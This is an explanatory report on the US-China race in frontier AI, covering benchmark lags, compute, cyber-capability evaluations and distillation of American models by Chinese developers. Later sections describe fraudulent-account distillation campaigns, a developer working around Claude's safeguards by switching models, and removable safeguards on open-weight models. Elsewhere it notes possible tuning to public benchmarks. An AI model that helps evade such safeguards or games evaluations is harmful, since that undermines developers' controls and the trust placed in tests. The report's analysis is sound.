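# The United States and China in frontier AI: who leads on capability, adoption and computing power, and what a summit could settle

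## The technology, the companies and the two governments' aims

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single model can write software, check a mathematical argument, summarise a contract or operate a computer for someone. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models. Both governments treat the technology as a source of economic and military strength, and during 2026 it became a regular item in talks between their presidents, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

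Which country is ahead depends on whether one measures capability, adoption or computing power. One country can have the better models while the other's spread faster, and either can have more computing power. These measures can differ in large part because of how developers make models and what the models cost to run.

### Training and running a model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the user's text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes how likely each possible token is to come next. Before training, the parameters are random and the predictions are useless. Engineers then run trillions of tokens of text and code through the model. After each batch, an algorithm measures the error in the predictions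 and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it.

Weeks or months of this, called pretraining, produce a model that contains a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably do what people ask. In a second stage, called reinforcement learning, people or other models grade its answers, or it attempts problems with checkable solutions, such as writing programs that have to pass a test. The algorithm then strengthens whatever led to a good result. Reinforcement learning is a large part of why current models can reason through long problems and work for hours as "agents" that take actions on a computer.

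Engineers measure compute, the computing power needed to train and run a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for every token in pretraining, and two per parameter for every token that the finished model reads or writes. A hypothetical but realistic model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens would need 6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion, or 1.2 × 10²⁵, operations for pretraining. That would take about 950 years on one modern AI chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or five weeks on 10,000 of them.

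Once trained, the model needs only about half a second of one chip's time to produce an answer of 1,000 tokens. But a service that gives a billion such answers a day uses as much compute in two months as pretraining did. A shortage of chips therefore limits both how many people a company can serve and how good a model it can build.

Training and running an AI model both consist mainly of multiplying very large grids of numbers, and an ordinary processor does too few calculations at once to be much use. AI chips, most famously the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia, do many thousands at once. They also need very fast memory, because they must repeatedly fetch parameters as the model generates text, and fast connections to one another, because a frontier model is too big for one chip. The US government restricts the sale of the most advanced chips to China through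 export controls, which require a government licence to send certain goods abroad.

Those limits have shaped Chinese engineering. Kyle Chan (2026), who studies China at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, described the results to the House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party in April. Chinese developers rely heavily on "mixture-of-experts" designs, which use only some of a model's parameters to process each token, so a model with a trillion parameters can need only as much computation as one a tenth its size. They store parameters in coarser formats, down to four bits each at Alibaba and Moonshot, which saves memory but can reduce quality. Some also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American developers use most of these techniques too, but Chan argued that Chinese developers use them largely out of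 necessity.

### Closed and open-weight models

The developer of a closed model keeps its parameters, or weights, on its own servers and sells access by subscription or through an interface that takes requests from customers' software. A developer can instead publish the weights, which lets anyone with enough hardware run and alter the model. Many people call such models "open-source", but "open-weight" is more exact because developers often keep the training data private.

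The developer of a closed model earns money from each use, can watch for abuse and can withdraw the product. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of that control and cannot recall copies others have made, but the people who run the open-weight model supply the chips and pay for the electricity. Most of the top American models are closed and many of the top Chinese ones are open. Chan linked this to a commercial split, in which American companies earn far more directly from their models while Chinese models have attracted cost-conscious developers.

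The split between open and closed models only partly follows national lines. OpenAI, Google and Nvidia also publish open-weight models, and Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that Alibaba had withheld the weights of its latest flagship.

### The developers

Five American companies matter most here. Anthropic makes Claude in two tiers. Fable is for the general public, and Mythos is for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (September 2026). The current version of both, 5.2, dates from November. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. Google's newest generation of models is Gemini 4, and the company also designs its own AI chips. Meta, which owns Facebook, once set the standard for open-weight models with Llama and now offers a model family called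 Muse. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes Grok.

In China, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are young companies that concentrate on models. DeepSeek's current series is V4.1. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, makes the GLM models. They compete with two much larger firms, Alibaba and ByteDance. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, has Qwen4-Max as its newest flagship model. ByteDance, which created TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot. Huawei also trains models, but it matters here as China's leading designer of AI chips. Its current chip series is the Ascend 950.

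### What each government says it wants

Trump set out the American aim in January 2025, in his first week back in office. Executive Order 14179 made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). Six months later, in the opening of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), he called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. A cybersecurity order of 2 June 2026 repeated the phrase "global AI dominance" and included a commitment to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries (Federal Register, 2026). After his September summit with Xi, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

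Dominance in this sense includes more than having the best model. On its web page for the *AI Action Plan*, the administration argues that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits. In July 2025, Trump also signed an order to promote the use of American chips, models and software abroad (reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, 2025).

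In official American documents since the autumn, "Super Intelligence" or "SI" means AI of any kind, whether or not it surpasses people. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to use these terms in place of "artificial intelligence", in an order printed in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Some agencies have continued to write "AI", as Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Researchers and companies normally use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond that of any human, as Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, did when he warned recently that it is coming soon.

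China's central document is the "AI+" initiative of August 2025, in which the State Council (2025), the country's cabinet, told every province and ministry to promote the "broad and deep integration of AI" across the economy and society. It lists specific uses, such as crop breeding, elder care, city planning and public tenders, and sets targets for the spread of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 2030. Chan took this as the key to Chinese policy. He told the committee that policymakers want a general-purpose technology that makes manufacturing, medicine, research and government work better, rather than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He attributed the preference partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to the shortage of chips and capital, which suggests that the emphasis could change if the shortage eased.

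Chan's account describes China's priorities well, but they do not limit its ambitions. The same State Council document calls for research into new model architectures, breakthroughs in AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, all of which a country needs to train frontier models. Eight years earlier, the State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) had set 2030 as the date by which China should lead the world in AI.

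The companies have their own aims, too. Chan acknowledged that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI, and that Chinese laboratories are working on coding and on long tasks for agents, two areas in which American laboratories compete hardest. Companies can talk about AGI without pursuing it, and such talk helps them recruit, so their choice of research is better evidence of their aims. That choice suggests that at least some Chinese developers have the same goal as the American ones.

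The two governments are further apart on international rules. China's State Council wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI worldwide. Xi said at the White House in September that AI must stay "always under human control". Two days earlier, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme to control AI". The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* contrasted the two remarks.

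The presidents have nonetheless kept AI on their agenda. In Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, they agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In Washington on 24 September, they agreed to set up a line for reporting AI incidents, according to a White House summary reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, by the American account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), they agreed that people should always have a part in military decisions that involve AI. Their fourth meeting is due at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Beijing had not yet confirmed that Xi would attend when the State Department announced it in November, according to La Opinión's *EE.UU. anuncia visita de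 Xi Jinping para la cumbre del G20* (2026).

### Three kinds of lead

A lead in capability means having the models that can do the most. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. They often express the gap between two countries as a lag, which is the time between one country's first model to reach a given score and the other country's first model to match it. In April, Chan put China's lag at several months or more.

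Adoption, or diffusion, is how widely and how deeply people, firms and public bodies use the technology. Counts of users and downloads partly measure width. Depth is harder to observe, because a factory that has rebuilt production around AI can look the same in a survey as one that has bought some licences. Compute is the stock of computing power for training and running models, which analysts count in operations or in equivalent chips.

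More computing power generally produces better models, but the relationship is loose. A developer that is behind can reach the same score with less computing power, because it can read published research, distil a stronger model (train its own model on the stronger one's outputs) and know from the start that the goal is achievable. Chan attributed the small gap between Chinese and American laboratories to a mix of efficient engineering, distillation, smuggled chips and computing power overseas.

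The most capable AI model is not necessarily the most widely used, because most work does not need the best model. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1, Axios reported. A company has little reason to pay that to sort customer complaints if a free model can do it well enough.

Open weights make the link between adoption and compute easy to misjudge, because users can run the models on their own hardware. If an American firm downloads one of Alibaba's open Qwen models and runs it in a data centre in Virginia, a Chinese model gains a user, but the work uses American compute and Alibaba may earn nothing. With a closed model, each new customer needs more of the developer's own chips, and chips that serve customers are unavailable for training the next model. Chinese models can therefore spread abroad even when China is short of compute,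 although the shortage limits any service that Chinese companies host themselves.

People who agree on all three measurements can still disagree about which one matters. Chan told the committee that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and a race to AGI. He doubts that it does, and expects the country that turns AI into broad economic and social gains to win in the long run. The main reason to think otherwise is what Wang, in the warning Giella quotes, calls "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems. If that process takes hold, a country a few months ahead might extend its lead before the other could catch up. Otherwise, a lead of a few months will probably matter less than how factories, hospitals and offices use the models they already have.

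## How far apart the best public models are

Since 2023, American companies have built every model that set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, found that the best Chinese model was seven months behind on average over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. That analysis ends in December 2025, but Epoch's newer scores imply an average gap of about six months for January to August 2026.

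Other estimates of the gap range from two months to nearly a year, and Stanford University's AI Index said in 2026 that it had "effectively closed". Much of the disagreement comes from which tests people choose and how they convert a difference in scores into time.

### A gap in points and a lag in months

The American lead can be measured as a gap in points between the two countries' best models or as a lag in months. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scores 157.3 points in the data Epoch AI published in September. The best American model on that day, Claude Fable 5, scores 162.5, so the gap was 5.2 points. The first American model to reach 157.3 was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, so the lag was 133 days, or 4.4 months.

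That lag is backward-looking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, distinguishes it from a forward-looking lag, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present score. The two are equal if both sides improve at the same steady rate, but the forward-looking lag is longer if the follower improves more slowly. Most published figures are backward-looking because a forward-looking figure requires a forecast.

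Comparing models across several years requires a scale that outlasts any single benchmark. An easy test stops separating good models once they all get nearly everything right, and weak models all fail a very hard one. Epoch's solution is item response theory, a method from exam design. It assumes that each model has one underlying capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then:

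1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch fits the values for all models and benchmarks together to match the known scores as closely as possible. Models don't have to take the same tests, as long as enough tests overlap to link them. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so 20 points represent the progress between June 2024 and August 2025.

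The size of the gap varies by task, which a single number can't show. Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing fast code for AI chips, scaling01 reported, but on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. A new model can also improve on one measure and get worse on another. In tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, Kimi K3 answered 46% of factual questions correctly, up from 33% for Kimi K2.6, but its hallucination rate was also higher, at 51% compared with 39%.

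### The lag in 2026

Epoch got its seven-month average by calculating the lag for every day. For each day, it took the best Chinese model then available and found the last day on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The longest lag was with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. No Chinese model surpassed it until May 2024.

The table applies the simpler first-to-reach rule to Epoch's scores as of 1 September 2026. It lists every model that set a Chinese record this year.

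| Chinese model | Released | ECI | First American model to reach that score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 5.7 months |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus (Alibaba) | 31 March 2026 | 149.4 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 7.8 months |
| GLM-5.1 (Zhipu) | 7 April 2026 | 150.9 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 4.6 months |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |
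| Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | 19 May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 5.2 months |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 4.4 months |

DeepSeek, probably the best-known Chinese developer abroad, is not on the list.

The lags at release average about five and a half months, but each lag is shortest at release. It then grows by a day every day until another Chinese model sets a record. Kimi K3's lag, for example, had grown from 4.4 months to 5.9 by 1 September. The average over every day from 1 January to 1 September is 6.3 months, which is the fairer comparison with Epoch's earlier figure of seven months.

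These figures are less exact than the decimals suggest. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The lag at release would be about seven months if the true score is at the bottom of that range and less than three if it is at the top. These lag estimates don't account for uncertainty in the American scores.

### Why eight points can mean four months or seven

Epoch AI also compared open-weight models with closed ones, which largely means Chinese models with American ones. Between 1 January and 28 May this year, the best open-weight model trailed by an average of eight points and four months. Yet Epoch has found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, gaining eight points would take about seven months rather than four.

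Most of the difference comes from what Epoch counted as catching up. Epoch recalculated the index many times, each time on a random resampling of the benchmark results, to see how much the scores depended on the particular results it had. It counted an open-weight model as having plausibly caught up if the model beat an older closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations, so a model that was probably still worse could pass. When Epoch required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew from four months to six.

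The rest comes mainly from the pace of progress. Fourteen points a year is a long-run average, but the frontier moves in jumps and rose faster than that over the winter. In the data behind Epoch's comparison, Kimi K2.6 has 151.6 points and GPT-5.5 Pro, which appeared on 23 April, has 159.4, a gap of 7.8 points. Gemini 3 Pro had passed Kimi K2.6's score on 18 November, so the American frontier covered those points in just over five months, a rate of about 18 a year.

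Six months is the better figure for comparing the two countries. The four-month figure is more favorable to the open model because it is based on an older model that the open one might conceivably match.

The gap in points also changes, because Epoch re-estimates old models as new results arrive. By September it had raised GPT-5.5 Pro's score to 161.7 and lowered Kimi K2.6's to 151.0, widening the gap from 7.8 points to 10.7 although neither model had changed.

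Epoch thinks its estimate may be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found them eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six on public ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public questions, deliberately or not. If so, a user with a new problem would experience something closer to the longer lag.

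American developers also report inflated scores. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) compared developers' own benchmark results with independent ones for 194 combinations of model and test. The developers' figures averaged five percentage points higher, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies.

### What a preference vote measures

Stanford's claim that the gap has "effectively closed" rests on a different kind of evidence. Its AI Index cited a 2.7% difference between the best American and Chinese models on Arena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations do with game results. On the usual scale, a model rated d points above another is expected to win a share of votes equal to 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

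A percentage gap between such ratings means little, because the zero point is arbitrary. If the leader has 1,500 points, 2.7% is about 40 points. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing any votes. Vote share is a more useful measure, and a model with a 40-point lead wins about 56% of the votes, which is indeed close.

But those votes are mostly about ordinary requests. When both models can write a decent letter or explain a tax rule, people choose by clarity, tone and layout. Few voters can check a difficult proof or will wait for a program that takes hours to write. A Chinese model can win this kind of contest. In July, Kimi K3 ranked above every American model on WebDev Arena, in which models build web pages, according to scaling01. Stanford's conclusion is reasonable for everyday chat but is weak evidence about the hardest work.

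The gap looks very different on long tasks. METR, a research nonprofit, measures how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported on trends that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, fitted to METR's data in September. Mozilla found that closed models could handle tasks that would take a person eight to 12 hours, and that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind. The task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so that lag means closed models can do tasks about 1.7 times as long. The difference is noticeable when a user hands over a day's work, but not for short jobs such as rewriting an email.

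### Kimi K3.1 Pro and a changing index

Reports put Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, three points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in October and about 18 points behind in late November. The gap widened because two things changed, not because the model got worse, and the reports conflict over how much each change mattered.

Artificial Analysis calculates its index as a weighted average of nine tests, with knowledge work, coding, science and general questions each making up a quarter of the score. The company chooses the tests and weights itself and regularly replaces tests that have become too easy. The tests are mostly in English, so the ranking is a poor guide to how well a model works in Chinese. Sebastian Raschka warns in *AA Intelligence Index* that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. According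 to his records, the latest switch, from version 4.3.2 to version 5, happened between 24 October and 1 November. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out just before the switch, so the three-point gap was probably measured on the old version.

Changing the test can by itself produce a shift of this size. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.15, the formula gives scores of 93% and 96% for two models with ECI scores of 157 and 162. On a benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty of 160, the same models get 39% and 57%. The harder test widens the gap from about four points to 18.

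The other change was that two competing models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* page lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 points on version 5.0.1 of the index, so a gap of 18 would put the leader at 64. Dividing the widening between the two causes would require scores for the October and November leaders on the same version. Subtracting three from 18 mixes two scales, so any exact split based on it is unreliable.

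Kimi K3's score also fell by 13 points, entirely because Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index. Tom's Hardware reported a score of 57 in July, three points behind Fable 5. In September, after the change, Kimi K3 scored 44 and the newer Fable 5.1 scored 53. The gap grew from three points to nine because both the tests and the rival model had changed.

Raschka avoids the problem in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) by using a fixed scale, version 1 of Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. For each open-weight model, he counts the days between the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high and the day the open model's weights were published. According to HeadTopics' summary, *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1's score, and Moonshot published its weights 64 days after Fable 5.1's release. On 3 December, Kimi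 K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, with 337 points to Fable 5.2's 368.

Part of the widening was real. On an unchanged scale, Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from level with Anthropic's current Fable model to 31 points below it in about a month. But the lag rose from 64 days to 93 simply because 29 days passed without a better open-weight model. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is closed and falls outside Raschka's comparison, so the lag for China as a whole could be shorter.

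Two to three months is still well below the four to eight months on the ECI, and much of the difference comes from the choice of index. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb used Artificial Analysis's scores and found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June. On Epoch's September scores, the same model was 6.9 months behind at release. scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on Artificial Analysis's scores and more than four months behind on the ECI.

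Scaling01 argues that Artificial Analysis measures everyday usefulness more than general capability. In the version current in July, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the weight. Developers in both countries train intensively for these skills because they are commercially valuable, so this is plausibly where Chinese companies are closest. Artificial Analysis is probably more useful to a company choosing a coding assistant, while the ECI is a better guide to which country is ahead in AI generally.

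### Is the lead shrinking, and is it a year?

The gap on the ECI narrowed from 6.9 points in January, when Kimi K2.5 appeared, to 5.2 in July, when Kimi K3 did. This may be partly because followers need less compute. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer that reaches the same capability six months later needs about 40% as much compute.

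Whether China will catch up depends largely on which trend is extended. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, found that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, though Mozilla's own chart is captioned "the gap resets every release cycle". Scaling01's trend lines cross in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never cross on the ECI. All of these projections are based on a small number of releases, so one strong model on either side can change them.

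Each Chinese record in the table came no more than eight months after an American model had reached the same score, and the only lag of over a year in Epoch's data ended in May 2024. For models that the public can use, this evidence counts against Trump's claim that the United States is ahead by a year or more. Chan's April estimate of several months or more fits the measurements much better.

The best case for Trump's figure relies on a forecast and includes models that are not on general release. Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Mythos Preview on 7 April, and scaling01 put it at about 161 points on the ECI. Extending the Chinese trend from July, scaling01 expected a Chinese model to match it in March 2027, a lag of 11 months, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. A year is well within that range. But Kimi K3.1 Pro may already have beaten the forecast. In October it matched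 Fable 5.1, a later version of a model that scores 162.5 on the ECI, on Artificial Analysis's tests. If it also matches Fable 5.1 on the ECI, the lag behind Mythos Preview was less than seven months.

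## What public rankings miss: unreleased models, specialised tests and copying

Public rankings leave out unreleased models because outsiders can't test them. An average score across many skills can also hide a wide gap between models in one skill. Nor does a score show how a model got its abilities. Chinese developers have trained models partly on the outputs of American ones, and the two sides disagree about how much of China's progress came that way.

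### Models the public can't use

The best-documented restricted models are Anthropic's. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined Mythos Preview in April and called it "a step up" over earlier models in cybersecurity (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). Anthropic also restricted its successor, Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that in July only a small number of companies had access, through Glasswing, a programme that helps makers of critical infrastructure find and patch flaws in their software.

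Holding models back distorts the measured lag only if one country does it for longer than the other. The lag between finished models equals the lag between public releases, plus the time American developers wait before release, minus the time Chinese developers wait. If the public lag is six months and the Americans wait three months while the Chinese wait one, the lag between finished models is eight months. If both wait three months, it is six.

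Leaving out unreleased models seems to have made little difference to public rankings of general ability this spring. GPT-5.5 Pro came out 16 days after Mythos Preview and matched its estimated ECI score, so the rankings were about two weeks behind, plus however long Anthropic had the model before announcing it. Mythos 5 may also be less far ahead of public models than it sounds, because Anthropic built the public Fable 5 on it. Fortune described Mythos 5 as reportedly the most capable model in existence at cyber tasks, which Fable's safeguards restrict most.

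Much less is known about unreleased Chinese models. The clearest case is a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that was better at hacking than the one Moonshot released. There may well be others, since a company or government with a secret model has little reason to announce it. Judging by the known cases, public rankings understate the American lead slightly in general ability and more in cybersecurity.

### The cyber tests of Kimi K3

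In July, Kimi K3 was much further behind in cybersecurity than on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder (2026). The cybersecurity evidence comes from a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (2026), who published their first results a week after the model's release.

Their main test was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model tries to build a working attack and earns credit for the stages it reaches, the last of which is running any code the attacker chooses on the target. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2%. The American models reached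 the last stage for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 never reached it.

The second test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten.

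On long tasks like this one, small differences in skill produce large differences in results. If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model that got each step right 93% of the time would finish all 32 steps in 10% of attempts, while one with a 98.7% success rate per step would finish in 66%. The sample is also small, as one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The complete failure at the last stage of ExploitBench is stronger evidence of a real weakness.

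UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary. Kimi K3's hosting limited which tests they could run, and their overall cyber rating for it rests on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network also had no defenders and included a deliberate route for the attacker. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once given network access, which is much easier than breaking into a well-guarded bank.

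The American models were also tested with their safeguards switched off. That is the right method for comparing what developers can build, but the public gets the versions with safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For an ordinary criminal, the practical gap between the two countries' models is therefore smaller than the difference between 32% and 76%, and the Chinese model may be more useful for some tasks.

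CAISI found something similar when it assessed Zhipu's GLM-5.2. The model would help develop attacks, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. It appeared more resistant to manipulation by users than other Chinese open-weight models, but anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can get around its safeguards.

### A wide gap in scores, a shorter one in time

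The lag on ExploitBench depends on when an American model first scored 32%, so it can't be read from the difference of 44 percentage points. AISI had tested two earlier Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on a broader set of problems. Some were short tasks that each required a particular skill, at four levels of difficulty, and others were long attacks on simulated networks. The gap between open and closed models had narrowed in 2026, according to a summary in *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders (Clark, 2026). The Decoder reported that AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months.

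That is about the same as China's lag on the ECI. It is compatible with Kimi K3's low scores because American models improved so quickly at cyber tasks this spring that a few months made a large difference. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both joint tests, scoring 32% against 24% on ExploitBench and reaching step 17 against step 11 on the network. The cyber results are therefore good evidence of a wide gap in ability in July, but they don't show that China was a year behind.

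Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, complicates this kind of test. The company removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning but kept general coding skills, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, the released model scored 81.0%, while a similar version without the risk-reduction measures scored 90.5%. The measures thus doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, though the released model still beat its predecessor.

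Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capability. A week earlier, China's government had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware. Whatever the company's motive, a Chinese model's low cyber score may now reflect its developer's decision. Outsiders would have to test the version Moonshot kept to learn what the company can build.

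### How distillation works

Distillation starts with a large collection of tasks, such as programming problems. The developer sends them to a strong "teacher" model, saves the answers and discards the bad ones, for example by running the code to see whether it works. It then trains its own "student" model on what remains. As in pretraining, the algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve the student's predictions, here by reducing this quantity:

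−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the task, yₜ is the teacher's token at position t, and p is the probability the student gave to that token. The sum is zero if the student gave every token a probability of 1, and it grows as the student gives the teacher's answer a lower probability.

A teacher model's reasoning is more useful for training a student model than its final answer, because the student can learn the steps as well as the result. American companies therefore hide or summarise much of their models' reasoning. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek using Claude in this way.

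Training on the answers takes far less compute than pretraining. Anthropic counted 151 million exchanges between Alibaba and Claude from May to July. If each contained 2,000 tokens, they would total about 300 billion tokens. The hypothetical pretraining run described earlier used 20 trillion, so training the same model once on all the exchanges would add only 1.5% to its compute. The student's developer also avoids much of the work of finding out which training methods produce good answers.

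Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reserves the term "illicit distillation" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* uses "adversarial distillation" for the systematic, unauthorised use of a model's outputs or reasoning to train another.

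### Why copied skills may be uneven

A model trained on another model's outputs learns best the skills those outputs demonstrate. According to Anthropic, the Chinese distillation campaigns mostly sought coding, data analysis, reasoning and software tool use. Many popular benchmarks test those skills. Claude's safeguards block much of its help with cyberattacks, so there are fewer good examples to copy. Distillation could therefore bring a model close to the frontier in a general ranking but leave it well behind on ExploitBench. The Decoder raised this as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's results.

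Anthropic's own experiments complicate that explanation. The company found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contain little about them, because general reasoning carries over. Both effects can be real, since better reasoning may improve a distilled model in every field, but less in those where it has seen few examples.

Zhipu's behaviour suggests that general exchanges weren't enough to copy cyber skills. Anthropic reports that before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried specifically to copy those skills from American models. It tried Fable first, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. But Kimi K3's cyber weakness may have other causes, such as Moonshot spending less of its limited compute on cyber training.

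### What the Americans allege

Anthropic first gave numbers in February, when it accused three companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 13 million to MiniMax, a smaller Shanghai developer, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek staff had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google described similar attempts on Gemini, according to Just Security.

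The numbers then grew quickly. Lawfare reported that Anthropic, in a June letter to lawmakers, attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to people affiliated with Alibaba. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five. Anthropic's totals cover different periods, so the daily averages calculated from them here are easier to compare.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
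|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

These counts are a poor measure of how much the student models learned. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help with its research and internal software. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as their own models' work. Moonshot did this almost 300,000 times in ten days.

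That last practice could distort a ranking directly, because a tester who sends questions to a Chinese company's own service might receive some of Claude's answers. Anthropic has not alleged that this happened with benchmark questions. Testers can rule it out by running published weights on their own machines, as AISI planned to do with Kimi K3 once its weights were available.

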